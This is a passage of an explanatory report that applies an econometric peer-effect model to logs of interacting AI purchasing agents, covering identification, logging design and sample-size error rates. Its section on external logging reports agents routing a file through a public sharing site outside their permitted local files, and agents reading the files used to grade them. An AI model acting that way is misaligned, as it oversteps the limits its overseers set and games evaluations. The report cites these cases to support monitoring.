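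The model also allows a peer's adoption to make an agent *less* likely to consider a supplier, so the group with the bigger effect isn't necessarily the two-channel one. Y could be the two-channel peer, with a negative effect on consideration that offsets most of a large positive effect on preferences.

To settle this, the analyst compares X with Y. The agent picks supplier 1 with probability 0.708 when only X is on it, and 0.236 when only Y is. In both cases exactly one preference peer has adopted the supplier, so the agent's way of picking is the same. The threefold difference must therefore come from consideration, and X measured against Y behaves like a consideration-only peer. When Z is also on supplier 1, the probabilities rise to 0.964 with X and 0.723 with Y, and their ratio falls from 3 to 4/3. The ratio would have stayed at 3 if Z affected only preference, so Z affects consideration,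 and so does X, which is in the same group.

This second route depends heavily on the assumption that peers of one type have equal effects. For example, peers X, Y and Z might all affect only preferences, with the agent trusting X and Z more than Y. If a trusted peer's adoption adds 1.5 to a supplier's score in the logit rule and Y's adds 0.5, the analyst would again find two groups. The ratio between X's and Y's effects would be 1.07 with Z on the default and 1.02 with Z on supplier 1, because the agent is then already so likely to pick the supplier that extra trust makes little difference. Because of this change in the ratio, the test would classify X and Z as two-channel, although no peer affects consideration. Unequal trust doesn't cause this error when the probe is a genuine consideration-only peer, since the probe's effect doesn't involve the choice rule. A map based on the direct route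 therefore deserves more confidence for software agents, whose instructions may tell them to favour one colleague over another.

### Step 4: measure the effect on consideration

Once the analyst knows every peer's type, the earlier comparisons also measure how strongly peers affect consideration. Agent 2's adoption of supplier 1 changes only the first factor in $P=Q\times D$, so the ratio of choice probabilities equals the ratio of consideration probabilities:

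$$\frac{Q_1(1\mid1)}{Q_1(1\mid0)}=\frac{P(1\mid10)}{P(1\mid00)}=\frac{0.627}{0.209}=3$$

Likewise, the ratio between two peers and one is $0.944/0.708=4/3$. If an agent has no consideration-only peer, the analyst can swap a two-channel peer for a preference-only one, as when comparing X with Y.

Kashaev and colleagues point out that this step does not require suppliers to enter the consideration set independently. The probability of picking a supplier is always the probability of considering it times the probability of picking it once considered. A search tool that returned two suppliers together would violate the independence assumption, but the ratios would still be valid, provided the consideration-only peer's move did not change the second factor. However, an analyst could not then work out how often the agent considers particular combinations of suppliers, which the remaining steps require.

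The ratios don't reveal the levels. A factor of three is compatible with a rise from 1/4 to 3/4, or from 1/10 to 3/10.

### Step 5: take a supplier off the menu

If an agent has a peer that affects which options it considers but not its preferences among them, an analyst can calculate what the agent would do if a supplier disappeared, even though the supplier was available throughout the log.

Suppose the company is thinking of dropping supplier 2. Let $q$ be the probability that Agent 1 considers supplier 2 while nobody uses it. Let $A$ be the probability that Agent 1 chooses supplier 1 when supplier 2 is in the consideration set, and $B$ the probability when it isn't. $B$ is the number the company wants, because an agent that never considers supplier 2 chooses as if it did not exist. With everyone on the default,

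$$P(1\mid00)=qA+(1-q)B$$

If Agent 2 now adopts supplier 2, Agent 1 becomes three times as likely to consider it, and $A$ and $B$ stay the same because Agent 2 doesn't affect how Agent 1 picks:

$$P(1\mid20)=3qA+(1-3q)B$$

The factor of three comes from step 4, applied to supplier 2. Multiplying the first equation by three and subtracting the second removes both $q$ and $A$:

$$B=\frac{3\,P(1\mid00)-P(1\mid20)}{3-1}=\frac{3\times0.209-0.151}{2}=0.238$$

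So without supplier 2, Agent 1 would choose supplier 1 in 23.8% of its decisions instead of 20.9%. The true model gives the same answer, $\tfrac14\times0.953=0.238$. Agent 1 chooses supplier 1 with probability 0.151 when it often considers supplier 2 and 0.209 when it seldom does. The calculation extends a straight line through these two points to where Agent 1 never considers supplier 2, which gives 0.238.

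Agent 4, which has no peers, shows why this is useful. It also picks each supplier with probability 0.209, and its probabilities never vary. In fact, it considers each supplier a quarter of the time, and would choose supplier 1 with probability 0.238 if supplier 2 were removed. But the same data would fit an agent that always considers the whole menu and picks by a logit rule with lower scores for the suppliers. That agent would choose supplier 1 with probability 0.264 after the removal. No amount of data on Agent 4's choices from the full menu can distinguish these two explanations. Changes to the menu would distinguish them, and Kashaev and colleagues prove that a consideration-only peer can stand in for those changes.

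Each such peer lets the analyst remove one supplier from the menu. With two such peers, the analyst can remove a second supplier by applying the formula again to the probabilities for the shorter menu. The result also covers only one agent's response while the other agents keep their current choices. Predicting how the whole group would behave after losing supplier 2 would require the new probabilities for all four agents. In the example, the method provides them for Agents 1 and 3, but not for Agent 4, which has no peers, or for Agent 2, whose only link has an unknown channel.

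### Step 6: recover the rest of the decision

If the analyst can shrink the menu to the default and one supplier, the probability of choosing that supplier is a product of two probabilities. For Agent 1 and supplier 1 it is $Q_1(1\mid0)\times R_1=0.238$, where $Q_1(1\mid0)$ is the consideration probability and $R_1$ is the probability of picking supplier 1 over the default. To separate the two factors, Proposition 3.6 assumes that for each supplier the analyst knows either one consideration probability or one probability of picking it over the default.

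Kashaev and colleagues suggest, for example, that a player on a gaming platform will certainly consider a game that all of the player's peers have just played. If Agent 1 in the purchasing example is likewise certain to consider a supplier that both its consideration peers use, then $Q_1(1\mid2)=1$. Dividing by 4/3 gives 3/4 when one peer uses the supplier, and dividing again by 3 gives 1/4 when neither does, so $R_1=0.238/0.25\approx0.952$.

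The analyst can then return to the full menu, where agent 1 chooses supplier 1 with probability 0.209. Decisions in which the agent considered supplier 1 but not supplier 2 contribute $0.25\times0.75\times0.952\approx0.179$. The other 0.03 comes from the one decision in sixteen in which it considered both, so it must pick supplier 1 in about half of those. The analyst can repeat this subtraction for larger sets, one size at a time.

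Without the extra fact, an analyst can still bound $Q_1(1\mid0)$. Agent 1 can't choose supplier 1 more often than it considers that supplier, so $Q_1(1\mid0)$ is at least 0.238. The probability of considering supplier 1 is four times as high when two peers use it, and it cannot exceed one, so $Q_1(1\mid0)$ is at most 0.25. The range is narrow because Agent 1 nearly always prefers a supplier to the default. If it picked the default half the time when choosing between a supplier and the default, the range would be 0.125 to 0.25.

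A search tool's output only partly shows which suppliers a software agent considered. If the tool never returned a supplier and the agent had no other way to learn of it, the agent didn't consider it. But even if the tool did return the supplier, the agent may still not have considered it.

The number of consideration-only peers needed grows with the menu. An agent choosing among ten suppliers would need nine such peers, while steps 1 to 3 would need at most three peers of any kind. With a realistic menu, an analyst might therefore recover who influences whom, and through which channel, but not the full decision rule.

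### A choice between yes and no

Step 2 needs at least two options besides the default. If the only question is whether to buy from supplier 1, there is no rival supplier for a second peer to adopt, so the analyst cannot form the double difference. In the example without supplier 2, Agent 1's probability of buying from supplier 1 would be multiplied by 3.00 when Agent 2 adopts it and by 3.11 when Agent 3 does. The analyst would know that both are peers, but not through which channel either acts. Step 3 doesn't need a second supplier, because both peers adopt the same one. If the analyst knew from another source that only Agent 3 affects how Agent 1 picks, Agent 2 would have to affect only consideration, and step 3 would still show that Agent 3 affects consideration too.

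Kashaev and colleagues meet this problem in their application, where each tea chain makes a yes-or-no choice about opening a new store in a given city. They therefore assume part of the network. They assume that a firm's profit from a new store depends only on the stores that it and its rival already have in that city, and that stores in neighbouring cities affect only whether the firm considers expanding there. They then estimate the consideration links from the data. Their main results hold when they re-estimate the model and allow a firm's own nearby stores to affect its profit. The application shows what the model can do when researchers supply the preference links, but it does not test the double difference on real data.

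Knowing the direction of the effects can also help tell the channels apart. In an example from Kashaev and colleagues, a person whose friends get vaccinated is more likely to consider vaccination but has less reason to choose it, because the friends are less likely to pass on the disease. If consideration effects are always positive and preference effects always negative, a peer that raises the probability of a choice must act at least partly through consideration, and one that lowers it must act at least partly through preferences.

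Many decisions in agent logs are yes-or-no, such as whether to approve a request or whether to pass a problem to a human. But when the agent chose among several options, a log that records only "switched supplier" or "did not switch" lacks the information that step 2 requires.

### Effects that cancel

The regularity condition rules out coincidences that would hide a peer or its channel. For example, with one supplier on the menu, a peer that acts through both channels might, by adopting the supplier, raise the agent's chance of considering it from 25% to 75% but cut the chance of then picking it from 90% to 30%. The agent would choose the supplier 22.5% of the time in either case, so its choices would not reveal the peer's influence.

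A larger menu makes such a coincidence harder to sustain. Suppose the agent can also choose a second supplier, which it likes as much as it liked the first before the peer arrived, and that it picks by the logit rule. The peer's adoption of supplier 1 now reduces the agent's probability of choosing it by 11%, or by 45% if a consideration-only peer is using supplier 2 at the time. Adjusting the numbers could make one of these effects vanish, but the other would remain, and the proof needs only one nonzero effect to find the peer. Kashaev and Lazzati rule out this kind of exact offset in their model of agents that attend to only some of their peers.

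The second part of the condition concerns the double difference. Suppose a preference-only peer's adoption doubles the agent's probability of picking supplier 1 from every consideration set, from 40% to 80% when the only alternative is the default and from 20% to 40% when supplier 2 is also in the set. If the second peer in the comparison is consideration-only, the double difference is zero, and the preference-only peer appears to affect only consideration. Plain imitation wouldn't cause this. If an agent copies its peer half the time and otherwise follows its own judgement, the peer's adoption raises a low probability by a larger factor than a high one, so the effect varies with the set.

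### When every peer uses both channels

The regularity condition rules out only coincidences. The method also requires every agent with a two-channel peer to have a single-channel peer, but agents with only two-channel peers could easily be common.

Suppose that Agent 2 affected Agent 1 through both channels, just as Agent 3 does. Both would have nonzero double differences, so step 2 would find that both affect preferences. Step 3 would have no consideration-only peer to use as a probe and, because the two effects would be the same size, no second group from which to construct one. The proof would then rely on the assumption, which rules out all the peers being two-channel, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that they are all preference-only.

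The assumption can be partly checked, however. If step 2 finds a consideration-only peer, the agent has the single-channel peer it needs. The doubtful case is an agent whose peers all affect preferences by the same amount. A careful reader would conclude from such a result that the peers are real but their channel is unknown. An operator who accepted the "preference-only" label would see no point in making Agent 1 consider every supplier at each decision, although doing so would remove part of its peers' influence.

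## What must a deployment's logs record?

To estimate choice probabilities, an analyst needs one log row for every decision, including decisions to change nothing. Kashaev and colleagues wrote about consumers and firms, so the log fields below are a proposed adaptation of their work.

| Part of the model | What to log |
|---|---|
| Agent | A fixed identifier, and the versions of its model, instructions, memory and tools |
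| Menu | The options available at that decision |
| Default | The option the agent always considers, logged like any other choice |
| Moment of decision | When the agent read its inputs, and when its choice took effect |
| Chosen option | A code from the menu, such as a supplier number |
| Choice configuration | What every agent held when the deciding agent read its inputs |

### Counting from a log

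A morning's log for the four purchasing agents might look like this, with 0 for the default:

| Time | Deciding agent | Held by Agents 1, 2, 3, 4 just before | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 09:07 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 09:15 | 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 09:21 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 09:30 | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 09:34 | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0 |
| 09:41 | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0 |
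| 09:48 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

To estimate how often Agent 1 picks supplier 1 when only Agent 2 is using it, the analyst finds the decisions Agent 1 made while Agent 2 was on supplier 1 and Agents 3 and 4 were on the default. There are three, at 09:07, 09:21 and 09:48. The 09:34 decision doesn't count because Agent 3 was on supplier 2 at the time. Agent 1 picked supplier 1 in two of the three, so the estimate is 2/3. The true figure is 0.627, but three decisions are far too few for a reliable estimate.

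Agent 1 itself was using supplier 1 at 09:21 and the default at the other two times. An analyst using the basic model counts the three decisions together, but one who allows for an agent's own current choice would count the 09:21 decision separately.

The configuration column is the hardest to fill, because no single agent's log contains it. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that record their model and tool calls with OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software. Each agent writes its own log, so following one request requires joining several logs. Filling the configuration column requires a join like this for every decision, and a missing log leaves a gap in every other agent's rows.

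### What counts as one agent

Kashaev and colleagues assume that each agent's way of deciding stays the same throughout the record. A new model or edited instructions may change it, so the analyst should treat the agent as new from that point, or at least check that the old and new versions choose in the same way. The analyst should also start a new count when a supplier is added to the available options.

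*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) proposes log fields that cover much of this, including the agent's identifier, the model's name and provider, and an optional hash of the input (a short code that changes when the input does). The full input differs at almost every call, so an operator who wants to spot edited instructions should hash them separately.

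One program can also count as several agents. In the tea-chain study, an "agent" is a pairing of a firm with a city, because each firm decides separately whether to expand in each city. A bot that buys both databases and sign-in services could likewise count as two agents. Their menus can differ, as long as each option on one corresponds to exactly one option on the other. If a manager approves every purchase, the logged choices are joint decisions by the bot and the manager, so the operator should log the bot's proposal as well as the final order.

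### Exact times and snapshots

When the log records every decision and the configuration at that moment, the analyst can calculate the choice probabilities directly by counting. Kashaev and colleagues cover this kind of data in their Proposition 3.7. The other kind they consider consists of snapshots at fixed intervals, such as a nightly export of each agent's current supplier. Between two snapshots, an agent may have switched and switched back, and if two agents changed, the analyst cannot see which changed first.

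Snapshots do show how often one configuration follows another after an interval $\Delta$. Let $\mathcal P(\Delta)$ be the table of those probabilities, and let $\mathcal W$ be the table of rates at which the group moves directly from one configuration to another. The two are related by a matrix exponential:

$$\mathcal P(\Delta)=e^{\Delta\mathcal W}$$

The analyst knows $\mathcal P(\Delta)$ and wants $\mathcal W$, but several rate tables can produce the same snapshots. This is the aliasing problem, which also makes a fast wheel on film seem to turn slowly backwards.

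*Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (Blevins, 2025) rules out candidates that allow impossible moves. Only one agent moves at a time, so any direct move that changes two agents' choices has a rate of zero. With 81 configurations, the theorem requires 40 independent restrictions of this kind, and the purchasing example has 5,832 zeros.

Proposition 3.8 applies this result to the peer-effect model, with the added condition that the eigenvalues of $\mathcal W$ are all different and no two differ by a multiple of $2\pi i/\Delta$. These eigenvalues describe how quickly the group's departures from its long-run shares fade. Kashaev and colleagues call this a regularity condition that generically holds, but the purchasing example violates it. Agent 4 has no peers and influences nobody, so with three options its part of the process has two equal eigenvalues.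 Many deployments probably contain such an agent.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and frequent snapshots avoid the difficulty. One of the older results that Blevins lists guarantees a unique $\mathcal W$ if, from every configuration, the next snapshot is more likely than not to show the same configuration. An analyst can check this in the data. If each of the four agents decides once an hour on average, the chance that nobody decides within ten minutes is $e^{-4/6}\approx0.51$, so snapshots every ten minutes would be enough.

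### Decisions to do nothing

Many logs record only changes, so they would omit the 09:15 row, in which Agent 4 stayed on the default. How much this omission matters depends on what the default is.

In the purchasing example, the default is a particular supplier, so a return to it appears in the log. Suppose Agent 1 makes one decision an hour on average while the other agents are on the default. When it holds either of the other two options, it switches to supplier 1 at a rate of 0.209 times an hour. The corresponding rates are 0.209 for supplier 2 and 0.582 for the default. These rates add up to one decision an hour, so the analyst can recover the decision rate even though the log omits repeated choices. This works only if Agent 1's current supplier doesn't affect its next choice.

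If the default is "do nothing", the logs never record an agent choosing it. The analyst sees only the two rates of 0.209, which could come from an agent that decides once an hour and picks each supplier 21% of the time, or equally from one that decides twice an hour and picks each supplier 10% of the time. Kashaev and colleagues say that even exact timestamps cannot separate the two, and in their application they set the rate to one decision per unit of time. Blevins has the same problem with records of bus-engine replacements, which show when a manager replaced an engine but not when the manager considered a replacement and decided against it.

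The influence map can still be recovered despite this loss. If an agent's decision rate is unknown but constant, it multiplies all of the agent's choice probabilities by the same factor, which cancels in the comparisons used to identify peers and their channels. The absolute probabilities remain unknown.

The map fails if peers affect how *often* an agent decides. Suppose alerts wake Agent 1 three times as often while Agent 2 is on supplier 1. Agent 1's purchases from supplier 1 would then triple regardless of which supplier Agent 3 was using, so Agent 2 would wrongly pass the test for a consideration-only peer. The error would be visible in Agent 1's purchases from supplier 2, which would also triple, whereas they should fall if Agent 2 were drawing attention to supplier 1. Logging every wake-up, including those that end in no action, prevents this error.

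### Schedules, rounds and parallel calls

Software agents seldom decide at random, independent times. A scheduler may start them on the hour, or a framework may run them in rounds where all choose at once. Kashaev and colleagues note that their results for recovering the network from choice probabilities still hold if all agents choose at the same time. On some of the 598 dates in their data, more than one of the 142 firm–city pairs opened a store.

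In a synchronous round, each agent responds to what the others chose in the round before, so the analyst should use the previous round's choices as the configuration. Shared schedules also make common causes more likely. Synchronous rounds are a bigger problem when the logs contain only snapshots, because Blevins's zeros rely on agents moving one at a time. If several rounds pass between snapshots, different rules for a single round can again produce the same data.

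When calls run in parallel, the time of an agent's action doesn't show what information the agent had. Agent 1 might read its inputs at 09:00:00 and place its order at 09:00:09, while Agent 2 switches supplier at 09:00:04. An analyst who sorts by order time would wrongly assume that Agent 1's inputs included the switch.

Errors of this kind can make a peer seem to act through the wrong channel. Suppose Agent 1 sees the others' choices on a shared page that updates late, so in a quarter of its decisions the page still shows everyone on the default. Agent 2's adoption of supplier 1 would then seem to multiply Agent 1's probability of choosing supplier 1 by 2.5 if Agent 3 is on the default, but by only 2.15 if Agent 3 is on supplier 2. The true factor is 3 in both cases. The analyst would conclude that Agent 2 affects how Agent 1 picks among the suppliers it considers, when Agent 2 affects only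 which suppliers Agent 1 considers.

Logs should record what each agent read and when. *Agent System Operations* (2026) similarly recommends, for general monitoring, that records of agent systems include the inputs and outputs of each step and the path of calls between agents and tools. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* describes a way to link each message's sending event to its receipt, which would show whether the message arrived before the agent made its decision.

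### Actions that happen once

The method needs each agent to choose repeatedly under different configurations. Kashaev and colleagues say it does not directly fit durable goods such as cars. An agent that permanently deletes a database or moves a company to a new payroll system makes that choice once, so its logs contain no repeated choices to count.

Starck's model suits such decisions better because each adoption can change the rate at which the remaining agents adopt. But if the agents are all alike and all connected to one another, an analyst cannot tell positive peer effects from a higher baseline rate using final outcomes, even if the order of adoption is known. Sparser networks are more informative because different agents then face the same number of earlier adopters.

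Sometimes an operator can redefine the choice so that it repeats. Opening a tea shop is costly to undo, but a chain can open another in the same city, and Kashaev and colleagues model each opening as one in a series. Similarly, if an agent signs a new three-year contract for every project, its current choice is the supplier on its latest contract. If it signs only one contract, it decides again only at renewal, and a year of daily rows would record the same decision hundreds of times.

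### Turning text into options

The best source for an agent's choice is a structured field, such as the supplier code in an order, because an agent may write that it will buy from supplier 1 and then buy from supplier 2. *AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework, stores an agent's deliberations separately from its operations, and the choice should come from the operation records.

Some choices exist only as text, such as which plan an agent endorses in a discussion. Someone must then find where the agent committed itself and match its words to an option. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built a coding scheme with ten kinds of action, in which "deciding" is separate from reasoning and planning. Two human coders who labelled the kind of action in 20 new sentences reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model and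 the main human coder reached 0.74. The sentences came from research papers about agents, so raw logs may be harder to code. The scheme can help locate a decision, but the operator must still write the list of options.

Even rare coding errors can distort the test for channels. Suppose the coder swaps suppliers 1 and 2 in 5% of Agent 1's purchases and makes no other mistakes. The factor of three for Agent 2's adoption of supplier 1 becomes 2.89 when Agent 3 is on the default and 2.40 when Agent 3 is on supplier 2. That gap is larger than the one from the late page. When Agent 3 uses supplier 2, Agent 1 usually does too, so errors make up a larger share of the purchases recorded as supplier 1. Before testing for channels, an operator should check a sample of the coded choices by hand.

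### Who could have seen whom

Access permissions can rule out some links before any counting starts. If only Agents 1, 2 and 3 can read the page of current suppliers, and Agent 4 receives no messages or other information about their choices, then none of them can influence Agent 4. That leaves nine of the twelve possible links to test.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a way to draw up such a list. Two agents can "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can communicate directly. A shared resource links them in one direction. Direct communication links them in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the response. Parisel then drops links whose potential impact falls below a threshold the company chooses.

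That threshold suits Parisel's aim of assessing security risk, but an analyst looking for influence should set it to zero. The impact score measures how far apart the two agents' permissions are in the company's systems. If Agent 2 can write only to the supplier page and Agent 1 can read only that page, their score is zero, and any positive threshold would remove a real link. Parisel also stresses that the score is not evidence that data flowed between the agents.

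A permission list can miss routes between agents. A script might copy one agent's output to a folder that another agent reads, or a supplier's public website might list its customers. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case disclosed by OpenAI in which agents were supposed to build a spreadsheet using only local files. When a fault stopped them from accessing one another's files, they exchanged the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing site. If the choice data suggest a link that the permissions rule out, the analyst should look for an unlisted route as well as a common cause.

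### Logging from outside the agent

An agent's own log can leave out how it learned of a peer's choice. If the agent runs a script that reads the supplier page, its log may show the command but not the page. AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. The record includes each file opened and each host contacted, even if the agent doesn't report them. Bühler and colleagues found no significant effect of this recording on running time.

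They tested the system on 77 tasks, running each three times. When all three runs of a task passed the usual tests, they found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, and in 7% the agent had read the files used to grade it. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* also covers logging systems that intercept an agent's activity at its tools or network gateways.

Logging from outside the agent can show that Agent 1 opened the supplier page shortly before a decision. If the operator keeps old versions of the page, it can also show which version Agent 1 received. If a complete record shows that Agent 1 had no access to Agent 2's latest choice, that choice cannot have affected the decision.

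## How much data does the method need, and how often is it wrong?

Even a complete log gives only estimates of an agent's choice probabilities, and chance can make two estimates differ when the true probabilities are equal. To measure how often this causes errors, Kashaev and colleagues simulated logs of the four-agent example at different lengths, 1,000 per length, and counted how often their method was right about Agent 1. Each agent makes about 800 decisions in the shortest logs and about 100,000 in the longest. The conditions are favourable because the simulated agents follow the model exactly and the logs include every decision to stay with the default.

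| Question | True answer | 800 decisions per agent | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Agent 2 a peer? | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Is Agent 3 a peer? | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Is Agent 4 a peer? | No | 66.2% | 75.1% | 82.8% | 91.6% |
| Is Agent 2 consideration-only? | Yes | 67.1% | 72.3% | 81.3% | 92.1% |
| Is Agent 3 consideration-only? | No | 37.4% | 49.4% | 78.7% | 100% |
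| Is Agent 3 preference-only? | No | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The method never missed a true peer. But in a third of the shortest logs, it also inferred a link from Agent 4, which influences no other agent. It did worse than a coin toss on Agent 3, misclassifying it as a consideration-only peer in 63% of the shortest logs.

### Why an unconnected agent looks like a peer

To test whether Agent 4 influences Agent 1, the analyst compares Agent 1's decisions when every other agent is on the default with its decisions when only Agent 4 has moved to supplier 1. Based on the model's long-run shares, 800 decisions by Agent 1 include about 61 of the first kind and 22 of the second. Agent 1 should pick supplier 1 in about 13 of the 61 and 5 of the 22. If it happens to pick supplier 1 in 7 of the 22, Agent 4 will seem to have raised the probability by half.

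Kashaev and colleagues therefore divide the difference in log probabilities by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. They draw a link if the result is further from zero than $0.15\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of decisions per agent. This cut-off is about 1.00 at 800 decisions and 1.73 at 100,000. A statistic with a standard normal distribution would exceed these cut-offs, in either direction, 32% and 8.4% of the time. In the simulation, Agent 4 got a false link in 33.8% of the logs with 800 decisions per agent and 8.4% of those with 100,000, close to what such a lenient cut-off should produce.

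A cut-off that rises as the log gets longer eventually eliminates false links, but this one rises very slowly. It would take about 470,000 decisions per agent to bring the false-link rate down to the conventional 5%. An analyst can get 5% without a longer log by using a cut-off of 1.96. In this example, that cut-off should still detect the effects of Agents 2 and 3, which are already some four to six standard errors from zero at 800 decisions.

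The percentages in the table apply to one link at a time. The four-agent network has seven absent links. If the method got each of them right 66.2% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all seven right in about 6% of logs. With 100,000 decisions per agent, it would get all seven right in 54% of logs.

### From four agents to fifty

Fifty agents have $50\times49=2{,}450$ possible links. If each agent has two peers, 100 of those links exist and 2,350 do not. At the error rate for 800 decisions, the map would contain about 794 false links, or eight for every true one. At the rate for 100,000 decisions, it would still contain 197 false links, two thirds of all the links on the map.

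A stricter cut-off removes false links but also some true ones. In the table below, a strong link has an effect of five standard errors, similar to those in the simulation, and a weak link has an effect of 2.5.

| Cut-off | Expected false links | Strong links found | Weak links found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 118 | 99.9% | 71% |
| 3.29 | 2 | 96% | 21% |
| 4.26 | fewer than 1 | 77% | 4% |

With the strictest of these cut-offs, the chance of any false link on the whole map is below 5%, but a missing link is almost no evidence against a weak influence. The right cut-off depends on how the map will be used. An operator who wants a list of agents to investigate can tolerate some false links, but one who plans to disconnect agents based on the map probably can't.

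Access permissions can reduce the number of false links without making the method miss more real ones. If they rule out all but 300 of the 2,450 possible links, the 1.96 cut-off produces about 10 false links instead of 118.

False links also distort later estimates of how strong the influence is. *Estimating Peer Effects Using Partial Network Data* (2025) simulated a simpler model based on peers' average behaviour, with a true peer effect of 0.538. In one set of simulations, the standard estimate averaged 0.472 when the researcher's network omitted 15% of the true links, and 0.380 when it wrongly linked 15% of the unlinked pairs. When most pairs have no link, the second error affects many more pairs than the first.

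### Why the channel takes longer to find

The test that misclassifies Agent 3 relies on the double difference, which combines four estimated probabilities. The least certain is the probability that Agent 1 picks supplier 1 when Agent 2 is on supplier 2 and Agent 3 is on the default. A log with 800 decisions per agent contains about 71 decisions made in that situation, and Agent 1 picks supplier 1 in about 11 of them. If it did so only 8 times by chance, the estimated log probability would fall by 0.32, which is more than the true double difference of 0.2256.

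The standard error of the double difference is about 0.37 at this length, so the estimate usually falls within the cut-off and the method labels Agent 3 consideration-only. A stricter cut-off of 1.96 would make this error more common. The method would then classify Agent 2 correctly 95% of the time but Agent 3 only about 10% of the time.

Only more data helps with both. To keep the 1.96 cut-off and still detect Agent 3's effect on preferences in 80% of logs, an analyst would need roughly 16,500 decisions per agent. That is almost two years for agents that decide once an hour, or eleven and a half days for agents that decide once a minute. The agents' models and instructions would have to stay the same throughout.

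These errors tend to favour the consideration-only label, because the method assigns it when it finds no double difference, and in a short log it will often find none, whatever the peer's true channel. An operator who believed this label for Agent 3 would wrongly expect Agent 3 to stop influencing Agent 1 once Agent 1 considered every supplier. Recording the channel as unknown would be safer unless the standard error is small enough to rule out a preference effect that matters.

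The last row of the simulation table looks much better because the test for a preference-only peer measures a larger effect (−0.8109) and compares situations in which both peers use the same supplier, which happen often. But the test uses Agent 2 as a consideration-only probe, so it depends on the previous step, which at 800 decisions identifies Agent 2 as consideration-only in just 67.1% of logs.

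Recovering the rest of the decision rule is even harder. When agent 1 considers only supplier 1 and the default, it picks supplier 1 with probability 0.953. With 800 decisions, Kashaev and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.19 for their estimate of this probability.

### Situations that seldom occur

The simplest form of the method estimates a separate set of choice probabilities for Agent 1 for each of the $3^3=27$ possible configurations of the other three agents. The other agents have 19,683 possible configurations when there are ten agents in total, and about $2.4\times10^{23}$ when there are fifty.

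The tests for links need only certain configurations of the agents' choices to recur. To test whether one peer influences an agent, an analyst holds the other agents' choices fixed, for example at the default. Suppose that each agent is on the default 58% of the time, as Agent 4 is, independently of the others. In a group of ten, the other eight agents are all on the default in about 1.3% of decisions, or 10 out of 800. In a group of fifty, this would practically never happen. The analyst could hold the others at another configuration, but with 48 of them, hardly any configuration would occur twice.

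The double difference needs decisions that Agent 1 makes while Agents 2 and 3 are on different suppliers, and influence itself can make these rarer. In the example, they are about 12% of Agent 1's decisions. They would be 25% if Agents 2 and 3 chose independently with the same overall shares.

Software agents may also vary much less than the simulated ones. An operator can set a language model to give its most probable answer every time, and an agent built on it may then choose the same supplier whenever it sees the same inputs. If Agent 3 picks supplier 1 in 999 decisions out of 1,000, there is a 45% chance that a log of 800 of its decisions contains no other choice. The analyst would then have almost nothing to compare Agent 1's behaviour with.

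Agent 1 rarely varying its own choices is just as much of a problem. Suppose it picks supplier 1 once in 1,000 decisions when no other agent uses that supplier. The 61 decisions with everyone else on the default would probably include no purchase from supplier 1. The estimated probability would then be zero, which has no logarithm, so the analyst could not calculate the effect of a peer.

The theorems avoid these problems because they assume positive probabilities and an unlimited log. If an agent never changes its choice in a real log, it might be immune to influence, or its peers might never have done anything that would have changed its choice.

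### What simplifying assumptions buy

For small and moderate samples, Kashaev and colleagues recommend a parametric model, which replaces the separate probabilities for each configuration with a formula that has a limited number of unknowns. For example, each peer's adoption of a supplier might add a fixed amount to that supplier's score. For one agent in a group of fifty, a formula with one unknown for each of the 49 possible peers in each of the two channels has 98 unknowns, plus a few for the suppliers. All 800 of the agent's decisions help to estimate each unknown, including decisions in configurations that occur only once.

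That is still only about eight decisions per unknown, so an analyst may also assume the network is sparse, meaning each agent has few peers. If no agent has more than two peers, each agent has 1,226 possible sets of peers instead of about 563 trillion.

Kashaev and Lazzati tested this approach on the five simulated restaurant-goers from their one-channel model. They recorded everyone's choices at fixed intervals and looked for the network and preferences that made the record most likely. With 50 snapshots they found the right network in 94.4% of 500 runs, and with 500 snapshots they found it in every run.

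Assuming that friendship is mutual and that everyone has one or two friends first narrowed the search from 1,048,576 possible networks to 112. A third assumption was that friends affect attention in the same way for every person and restaurant. All three were true in the simulated data. An analyst of AI agents would have to guess whether they hold, and mutual influence would be a poor guess for a group in which one agent gives instructions to the others.

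Each person made about 500 decisions between one snapshot and the next, so the 50 snapshots span about 25,000 decisions per person. The effects of any particular choice had faded by the next snapshot, so the snapshots mainly show which choices tend to occur together and contain little information about who moved first. The method makes up for this by assuming that friendship is mutual. It would probably mistake two agents that respond to the same price changes for friends.

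Finding the network was also easier than measuring the influence. Kashaev and Lazzati gave their estimator the true network and preferences, then used it to estimate the probability that a person considers a restaurant no friend has chosen. The true probability was 0.25, and even with 50 snapshots the estimate had a bias of 0.165.

Kashaev and Lazzati model agents that attend to only some of their peers, and they assume that attention to one peer doesn't affect attention to another. For an agent with ten potential peers, this assumption cuts the unknowns in the attention process from 1,024 to 10 for each configuration. It would fail for an agent that reads its peers' choices from a shared page, since the agent would see either all of them or none.

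A longer log won't correct an error caused by a wrong simplifying assumption. For example, if an agent has three peers but the analyst allows only two, the model may attribute the third peer's influence to whichever agent behaves most like that peer. More data will then shrink the standard errors but leave the estimate wrong.

### The tea-chain application

The one real application of the two-channel method depends heavily on such assumptions. By the end of 2020, Nayuki had 485 stores and Heytea had 729, in 71 Chinese cities between them. The 142 firm–city pairs that serve as agents therefore average fewer than nine stores each, and the openings fall on only 598 dates. This is too little data to count choices separately for each configuration.

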